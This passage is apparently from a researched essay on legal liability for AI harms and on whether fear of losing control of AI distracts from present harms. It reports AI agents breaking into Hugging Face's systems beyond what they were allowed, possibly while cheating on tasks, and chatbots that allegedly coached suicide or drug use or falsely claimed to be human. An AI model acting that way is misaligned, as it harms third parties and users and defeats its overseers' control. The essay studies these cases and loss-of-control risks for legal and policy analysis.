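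Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which published its reasons as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase often misattributed to the airline. The airline didn't explain its position. It would have been just as odd if a human had given the advice, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

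The tribunal replied that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for all of it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

Small-claims decisions carry little weight as precedent, and the Air Canada decision dealt with a weak version of the argument. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to consider a system whose behaviour had surprised its developers.

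### California's law against the excuse

California's legislators heard about Moffatt when they debated AB 316, a bill to stop companies from blaming an autonomous machine. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) attributes the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline and cites the case as its only example of the defence being tried. The office knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried the defence, but Air Canada was only a user of a chatbot. The legislature seems to have acted mostly as a precaution.

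Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the law's signing that October.

The law still allows every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant may also offer evidence that another person or entity, such as the injured user, was partly at fault. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and the user's share of the fault at 30%, the company would pay $700,000. Participants in Joo's experiments could also assign part of the blame to the AI, which a company in California apparently can't ask a jury to do.

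TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained. The amendment was fair to defendants, who need to explain what happened, but it also lets them present much of the account that the bill bars as a defence. Suppose a company's agent breaks into a supplier's computers. The company can't plead that the agent acted alone, but it can show that the agent had never done this in testing and argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The jury will hear nearly the same facts, though the company will have to defend its testing, which it could have avoided by pleading machine autonomy.

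Plaintiffs can overstate the law as well. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him on combining drugs. In their complaint, quoted in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026), they cite the law and say defendants will be liable "no matter how clever, independent, willful" their product may be. But the parents still have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the death. Nelson also died before the law took effect, so the parties may dispute whether it applies.

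### What chatbot makers have argued

The best-known early case against a chatbot maker was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a role-playing app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked.

The company's main defence was free speech. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, sets out the company's arguments that the First Amendment protects this kind of expressive content and users' right to receive it, and that product-liability law does not cover a service or the ideas it conveys. The defendants also denied having a special relationship with Sewell that would oblige them to protect him. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

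Calvert points out that a court relying on the users' rights can avoid asking whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. Garcia's lawyers wanted the court to consider that question. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, they accused the defendants of attributing speech to "a non-person entity" and cited an earlier case about Blackie, a talking cat.

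In Garcia, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let the company invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The court drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human still makes an expressive choice after handing the decision to an AI tool. On this reasoning, a company weakens its free speech claim by stressing how independently its model acts, so machine autonomy counted against the defendants.

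The court also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms. It allowed a deceptive trade practices claim based partly on allegations that the chatbots insisted they were real people. Anthropomorphism was therefore part of the case against the company, although critics of the industry expect it to protect companies. But a court assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it decided only that most of the claims could go ahead.

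The lawsuits never reached trial. Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle several such lawsuits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The dismissal left open whether the chatbot's output was speech and whether anyone had been negligent.

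OpenAI blamed the user in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him harmful information. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, and pointed out that its terms prohibit such use. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

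These arguments conflict. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but they also suggest that it had prepared for users in this kind of distress. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is likewise evidence that somebody at OpenAI had foreseen such use. "Unforeseeable use" is therefore the weakest argument, unless OpenAI means that nobody could have foreseen how the safeguards would fail over a long series of conversations.

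Raine is now one of a group of cases in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order that consolidated twelve of them after a hearing on 30 January 2026. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" rather than a product in these proceedings, the National Law Review reports in *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the product-liability claims could fail. Another family's suit joined the proceedings in late October.

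The table lists the main arguments and considers whether AB 316 would bar each of them in a California court.

| Argument | Who made it | Would AB 316 bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers for its own words | Air Canada, as the tribunal understood it | Yes |
| Users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech | Character Technologies | No |
| The chatbot is a service, not a product | Character Technologies, OpenAI | No |
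| The company owed the user no duty | Character Technologies | No |
| The user broke the terms or misused the product | OpenAI | No |
| The chatbot did not cause the death | OpenAI | No |

Neither Character Technologies nor OpenAI is known to have argued that its chatbot acted autonomously. They may not have needed to, because a chatbot replies to a person, whom the company can accuse of misusing it. Petra Molnar suspects that companies call AI a tool after a mundane harm and autonomous after a spectacular one, and OpenAI's answer to the Raines fits that suspicion. Lawsuits about agents will better show whether companies plead autonomy, because there may be no outside user to blame, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

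### What a company could have foreseen

If a company can't plead that its model acted autonomously, it may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did. The Florida court's order shows how limited that argument can be. The court applied a state precedent, *McCain v. Florida Power*, under which people have a legal duty whenever their activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others and they can control that risk. Garcia didn't have to show that anyone had predicted a particular conversation. She alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, after employees warned that people read too much meaning into a machine's text. The founders then left Google and built their own chatbot.

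The same reasoning applies when a company says it could not control its model. The court held that the defendants had created a risk "by releasing" the app and were in a position to control it. A company that can't predict its model can still decide not to release it, or not to run it where it can reach other people's computers. Other states have their own tests, but a defendant anywhere would have trouble explaining why a model too unpredictable to control was safe enough to use.

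Test results can help either side. Suppose an agent tries to break into an outside system in 5 of 10,000 tests. The company may call this rare, but if it then runs the agent a million times under similar conditions, it should expect

1,000,000 × 5 / 10,000 = 500 attempts

Behaviour that nobody saw in testing may still be quite foreseeable at the scale on which companies use their models. If the agent makes no attempts in 10,000 independent tests, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 300 attempts in a million runs.

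Documented misbehaviour makes the defence much harder because it gives the company notice, as the alerts before the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI that have since come to light. These will help show what OpenAI should have expected afterwards, but they are evidence of what it knew in July only if someone there knew of them by then.

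A company's published rules for its model can also give a plaintiff evidence. Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she could stop her medication over 25 days. Her parents' lawyers compared two parts of OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue in the complaint that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The comparison doesn't prove that a firm rule would have worked, since copied text may be easier for a model to recognise than dangerous advice. OpenAI had not yet answered the suit, but said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

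A company might conclude that it should test and publish less to avoid creating evidence against itself. Negligence law discourages this because courts consider what a careful company would have known. Garcia's lawyers used that standard when they argued that the defendants knew what their chatbot would do "or in the exercise of reasonable care should have known", as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. But a plaintiff can prove what a company wrote in a report much more easily than what it would have found in a test it never ran, so some of the incentive to test and publish less remains.

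### Dangerous animals and dangerous activities

The law has long dealt with property that acts on its own. Under the traditional American rule, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger is liable for injuries its wildness causes, however carefully it was confined. The owner of a dog or other domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the particular animal was unusually dangerous. Lawyers call this the one-bite rule, although a growl may be enough to put the owner on notice, and a careless owner can be liable for negligence even without notice. California and many other states have since made dog owners liable even for a first bite.

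An AI company would rather have the law treat its models like dogs than like tigers, because it could then argue that each new model is a new animal with no history of biting. OpenAI would struggle to argue this about the attack on Hugging Face, because agents running on related models had already broken its rules. It would do better to dispute which tendency it knew about. Traditionally, the owner of a dog that is known to bite is not strictly liable when the dog knocks over a cyclist out of friendliness. OpenAI had published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks, and a court would have to decide whether that gave the company notice of a tendency to break into other companies. Evidence that the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat would help the plaintiff.

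Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. The standard example is blasting with explosives, where a company pays for the damage it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under the usual modern test, an activity qualifies if it isn't in common use and it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training would meet the common-use condition more easily than ordinary chatbot use, because only a few companies train the most advanced models while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A theft of passwords might not meet the risk condition because the harm isn't physical.

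Weil wants liability to go beyond negligence because a victim would otherwise have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company neglected, which is difficult if nobody knows how to make such a model safe. He also wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses that reveal a risk too large for any company to insure. In a hypothetical example, an incident causes $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. No company could pay $1 trillion, but the expected cost of that larger disaster was $100 million. Ordinary compensation would charge the company only $10 million, whereas Weil's proposal could make it pay for the risk it took as well.

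Strict liability would be awkward for both sides of the criti-hype dispute. Its supporters, including Porcaro and Mowshowitz, need to show that the danger persists despite reasonable care, and companies give them evidence whenever they say that no laboratory has solved misalignment. Heidy Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the break-in is strong evidence of negligence, but it would also help OpenAI argue that the activity isn't abnormally dangerous. A plaintiff can plead negligence and strict liability in the alternative. OpenAI would have more difficulty answering both, because to escape strict liability it would have to argue that reasonable care makes its agents safe, and to answer the negligence claim it would then have to explain why they weren't safe in this case.

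### Crimes that require intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it unlikely that anyone will go to prison over the Hugging Face break-in, although Timnit Gebru had expected somebody to. Les Leopold explains in Common Dreams that the law punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a protected computer without authorization, with sentences of up to twenty years. He asks what happens if a company's program does this and the company says it didn't know. Prosecutors can't charge software, and a company generally commits a crime only through the acts and intentions of people who work for it.

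AB 316 would not close this gap, even if every state copied it. The law stops a defendant in a civil case from arguing that the AI did it. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove intent, so an employee who never meant the agents to enter Hugging Face doesn't need that argument. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. If staff had watched an agent enter another company's system and let it continue, the outcome might be different, because prosecutors could try to prove that they intended what it did next.

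The same difficulty arises in civil court in some of the ChatGPT lawsuits. According to the motion that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, four of the eight cases cite a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide as a basis for negligence. The plaintiffs will probably have to explain whose deliberate act it was. Garcia's lawyers also relied on a criminal statute, one that applies only if a person intentionally simulates sexual activity. The defendants objected that the complaint described no such simulation, and the court let the claim proceed without deciding whether a chatbot's maker could have had the necessary intent.

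Leopold wants prosecutors to test the hacking law in court and Congress to amend it if they fail, so that executives can't avoid responsibility by delegating illegal acts to a machine. A new offence could cover the break-in without requiring proof that anyone intended it. California already makes it a felony to knowingly keep a dangerous animal without ordinary care if the animal kills somebody who took reasonable precautions. A similar law for AI could punish people who knowingly run a dangerous agent without proper containment. Its drafters would have to decide how much an employee must know to be guilty, or on-call staff could be prosecuted instead of the executives who set the schedule.

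The gap is narrower than it looks, because victims can also sue under the hacking law for certain losses, and ordinary negligence claims don't require intent. Still, a fine or settlement is a much lighter penalty for a rich company than prison is for an executive. In criminal law, "the AI did it" may currently be a good defense if it is true.

### The investigations of OpenAI

According to Nguyen and colleagues, by 3 November 2026 OpenAI faced inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court for a temporary injunction. California's attorney general sued later that month, seeking civil penalties, an injunction and an order to abate the danger.

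The officials describe the conduct differently. Alabama and Montana announced investigations into a data breach, a familiar term that puts the focus on a company's security. The FTC is interested in marketing as well as safety, so it can compare what OpenAI and Anthropic told the public with what they knew. Senator Josh Hawley's announcement covered both hacking and the existential risk of AI products. The worry that talk of rogue agents will help the company's defence applies most to his inquiry, but he too names OpenAI as the party under investigation.

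In its complaint, California dismisses talk of rogue AI but relies on the models' known bad tendencies. OpenAI can dispute that those tendencies made the break-in foreseeable, or that reasonable precautions would have prevented it, without claiming that its agents acted on their own.

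## Whether fear of losing control crowds out present harms

A lawyer in a state attorney general's office who spends a month on the Hugging Face break-in can't spend that month on chatbots that harm children. Critics think fear of losing control draws attention away from present harms in the same way, on a much larger scale. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in reply.

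The distraction argument makes a causal claim that talk of losing control reduces something people need to deal with present harms, such as public concern, press coverage, research money, legislators' time or enforcement. For the claim to be true, there must be less of it than there would have been without the talk, whether or not the amount has fallen over time.

Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI risks one year, 5 of them on loss of control, and 200 the next year, 40 of them on loss of control. Present harms drop from 95% of the coverage to 80%, but the number of articles about them rises from 95 to 160. A critic could cite the falling percentage as evidence of crowding out, and a safety researcher could cite the rising total as evidence against it. Neither figure is enough, because we would also need to know how many articles on present harms the paper would have printed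 that second year without the alarm about loss of control. If it would have printed 180, the alarm crowded out 20 articles, but if it would have printed 140, the alarm led to 20 more.

### Two premises and four effects

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and news reports. Most of them are philosophers, and Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

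Their first premise is that talk of existential risk, which they take to mean human extinction, increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI when they draft laws. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today.

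Their best objection is that warnings of extinction may not have caused the rise in funding. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion while these warnings were becoming common, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both. Executives also had plenty of influence over policy before this debate, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down.

*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by 18 American state committees on AI, supports the point about executives. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only 3 from civic groups. Yet none of the 18 reports mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. Companies can evidently dominate a discussion of AI even when fear of losing control plays no part in it.

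Other objections are weaker. Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies don't steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and OpenAI employees who complained that restrictive agreements kept them from warning regulators about safety. But a company can apologise for a scandal, silence its staff and still prefer to talk about distant risks at a hearing.

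They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which shows that he wasn't distracted. However, the legislature had to debate and pass the vetoed bill first, and critics say the subject uses up legislative time, among other things.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that more attention to one risk doesn't always mean less for another. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might want to spend money on removing biased and toxic text from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

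They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which is a fair judgment of the argument as the press has usually presented it. But the claims may still be true, and the simplest version of the argument, that officials have limited time, doesn't depend on any of the four effects.

### What frightening headlines did to readers

Public concern is the only one of these goods that anyone has tested experimentally. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

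One group in each study read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

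Headlines about existential risk from AI made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
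|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study was larger and found no such drop, but it had no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

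Participants in the third study also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

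Her caution is justified, because participants in these experiments could give every risk a 10, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Joo's experiments on blame showed that this difference matters, since the company's score fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their article tests distraction with the free ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than months of news. Freire and colleagues conclude that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

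### Front pages and grants

The press has covered loss of control less than the argument suggests. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the harms reported in 16,312 articles from 27 countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. Existential risks, including loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.2% of the articles. Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6%, and legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination in 32.9%. GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category, which is too few errors to explain why societal risks appeared seven times as often as existential ones.

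*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) gives the critics a little more support. It used the same news archive and dates, so it isn't an independent check, but it sorted the harms differently. In American articles, failures and limitations of AI systems got about as much coverage as discrimination and toxic content (20.0% and 20.2%). However, the first category includes ordinary unreliability as well as AI with goals of its own. Across the six countries studied, the least covered category (9.3%) was the one that includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use, which is closest to the harms chatbots may do to vulnerable users. This neglect is consistent with the distraction argument. But Megan Garcia sued Character.AI only in October 2024, the last month of the sample, so journalists may not have had many cases to report yet.

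Overall alarm also grew. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release, and that more articles mentioned "AI risks" without explaining which risks they meant. Such vague warnings could take space from coverage of specific harms without mentioning loss of control. However, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, found that they emphasised AI's current effects over speculation about the future.

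Evidence on research money is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues say that funders continued to support organisations working on AI ethics. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation gave $1 million over three years to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. In August 2023, five months after the pause letter, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. If the alarm that spring persuaded some of them to fund work on AI, it increased funding for the critics' causes.

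But foundations can take longer than a few months to change their priorities, and a grant to one institute is weak evidence about a field. A better study would track the same funders for several years and compare the applications they accepted and rejected. It would also have to track what researchers choose to work on, because a young researcher who chooses to study runaway agents isn't studying discrimination in hiring software.

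### What legislators wrote about

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, classified them by the risks they mentioned and by whether they set out measures in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
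|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |

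These figures limit how much fear of losing control could have displaced other topics, at least by number of documents. If officials had replaced all 38 documents on AI pursuing its own goals with documents on discrimination, the discrimination count would have risen from 87 to at most 125. The environment and concentrated power, which critics of the industry care about a great deal, got little attention, but so did AI pursuing its own goals, so this fear probably didn't displace them.

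However, counting documents doesn't measure the time spent on each issue. A bill on catastrophic risk may occupy one committee for months, while another may add a line about privacy to a spending bill in an afternoon. The count also ends before the Hugging Face break-in and leaves out general laws, such as consumer protection laws, that officials can use against AI companies.

*Regulating AI* found that 61% of the state committ ​ee reports it examined discussed discrimination and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals, a risk mentioned in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. The reports also covered the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks. If anything distracted these committees from present harms, enthusiasm about AI is a more plausible cause than fear of extinction.

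Some legislators did raise the fear of losing control. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements from American senators, including four who wanted the government to assess the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Four other senators proposed a framework for extreme risks that focused on AI helping people make weapons, which is misuse rather than loss of control.

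In Britain, a House of Lords committee adopted the critics' position. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Legislators who have heard this argument can guard against being distracted, which makes the distraction effect harder to detect.

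*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Job displacement and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of the threats that members discussed. Because the study is limited to debates about work, it can't show whether fear of runaway AI left parliaments less time to hold them.

### Children and chatbots

California acted on both loss of control and present harms within two weeks in 2025. On 29 September Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. On 13 October he signed SB 243, which since January 2026 has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. The Federal Trade Commission had also ordered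 seven companies that September to explain how they protect children who use such chatbots.

Fear of losing control didn't prevent action on chatbots, but it could have delayed or weakened it. California passed SB 243 after the parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had sued, and their cases put strong pressure on politicians. Without the competing fear of losing control, the legislature might have passed the bill a year earlier or made it stricter. Newsom did veto a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243, but his stated reason was unrelated to loss of control. He said the bill might end up banning children from using these products altogether.

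The timing can't prove the opposite theory either, that one alarm helped the other, because ChatGPT's spread could have made both subjects urgent. A useful study would compare two legislatures that received similar numbers of complaints about chatbots, only one of which had spent much of its session on catastrophic risk, to see which acted on the complaints sooner. Studying enforcement would require staff records. The FTC asked companies about children in 2025 and sent subpoenas about safety incidents in October 2026. Nobody outside the agency can tell whether it moved lawyers from the first inquiry to the second, which would be a clear case of distraction.

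### When one alarm helps another

Fear of losing control might also increase support for action on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues argue that this fear strengthens the case for regulating companies now. Some rules also address both loss of control and present harms. A duty to report serious incidents could uncover an agent that broke into another company and a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, provided the legislature defines "incident" broadly enough. SB 53, however, defines it mainly in terms of catastrophe.

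The experimental support for such a spillover is slight, because only one of Hoes and Gilardi's positive estimates was statistically significant. People who rate a danger as greater also don't necessarily vote or donate accordingly.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and suggest that safety campaigns would do better to start with present harms. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the threat to their own lives. They say concern rises more in response to nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, extinction draws little public attention away from present harms, though it may draw more among officials and funders, who hear about it more often.

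### Which questions an inquiry asks

Nguyen and colleagues have a narrower worry, that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in will focus on why the agents misbehaved and neglect who restarted the tests. This could happen even if present harms lost no attention overall, because the break-in was itself a present harm.

None of the counts can show this. A federal document about AI pursuing its own goals is counted in the same row of the table whether it demands a company's internal emails or funds research on training methods. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate risks, not to decide what to investigate.

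An experiment could test the claim directly. Researchers would give congressional staff the same file on an incident, but introduce it to half of them as a case of rogue agents and to the other half as a security failure at OpenAI. Each person would write only ten questions for a hearing, so they would have to choose what to ask about, as they do in a real hearing. If the security-failure group asked an average of seven questions about the company's decisions and the rogue-agent group only four, the rogue-agent wording would have displaced an average of three questions about the company. If both groups averaged seven, the critics would have little reason to object to the word "rogue" in a hearing's title.

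Researchers could also count the questions in real hearings, but a senator who says "rogue" may already have been more interested in the machine than in the company. The experiment avoids this problem by assigning the wording at random.
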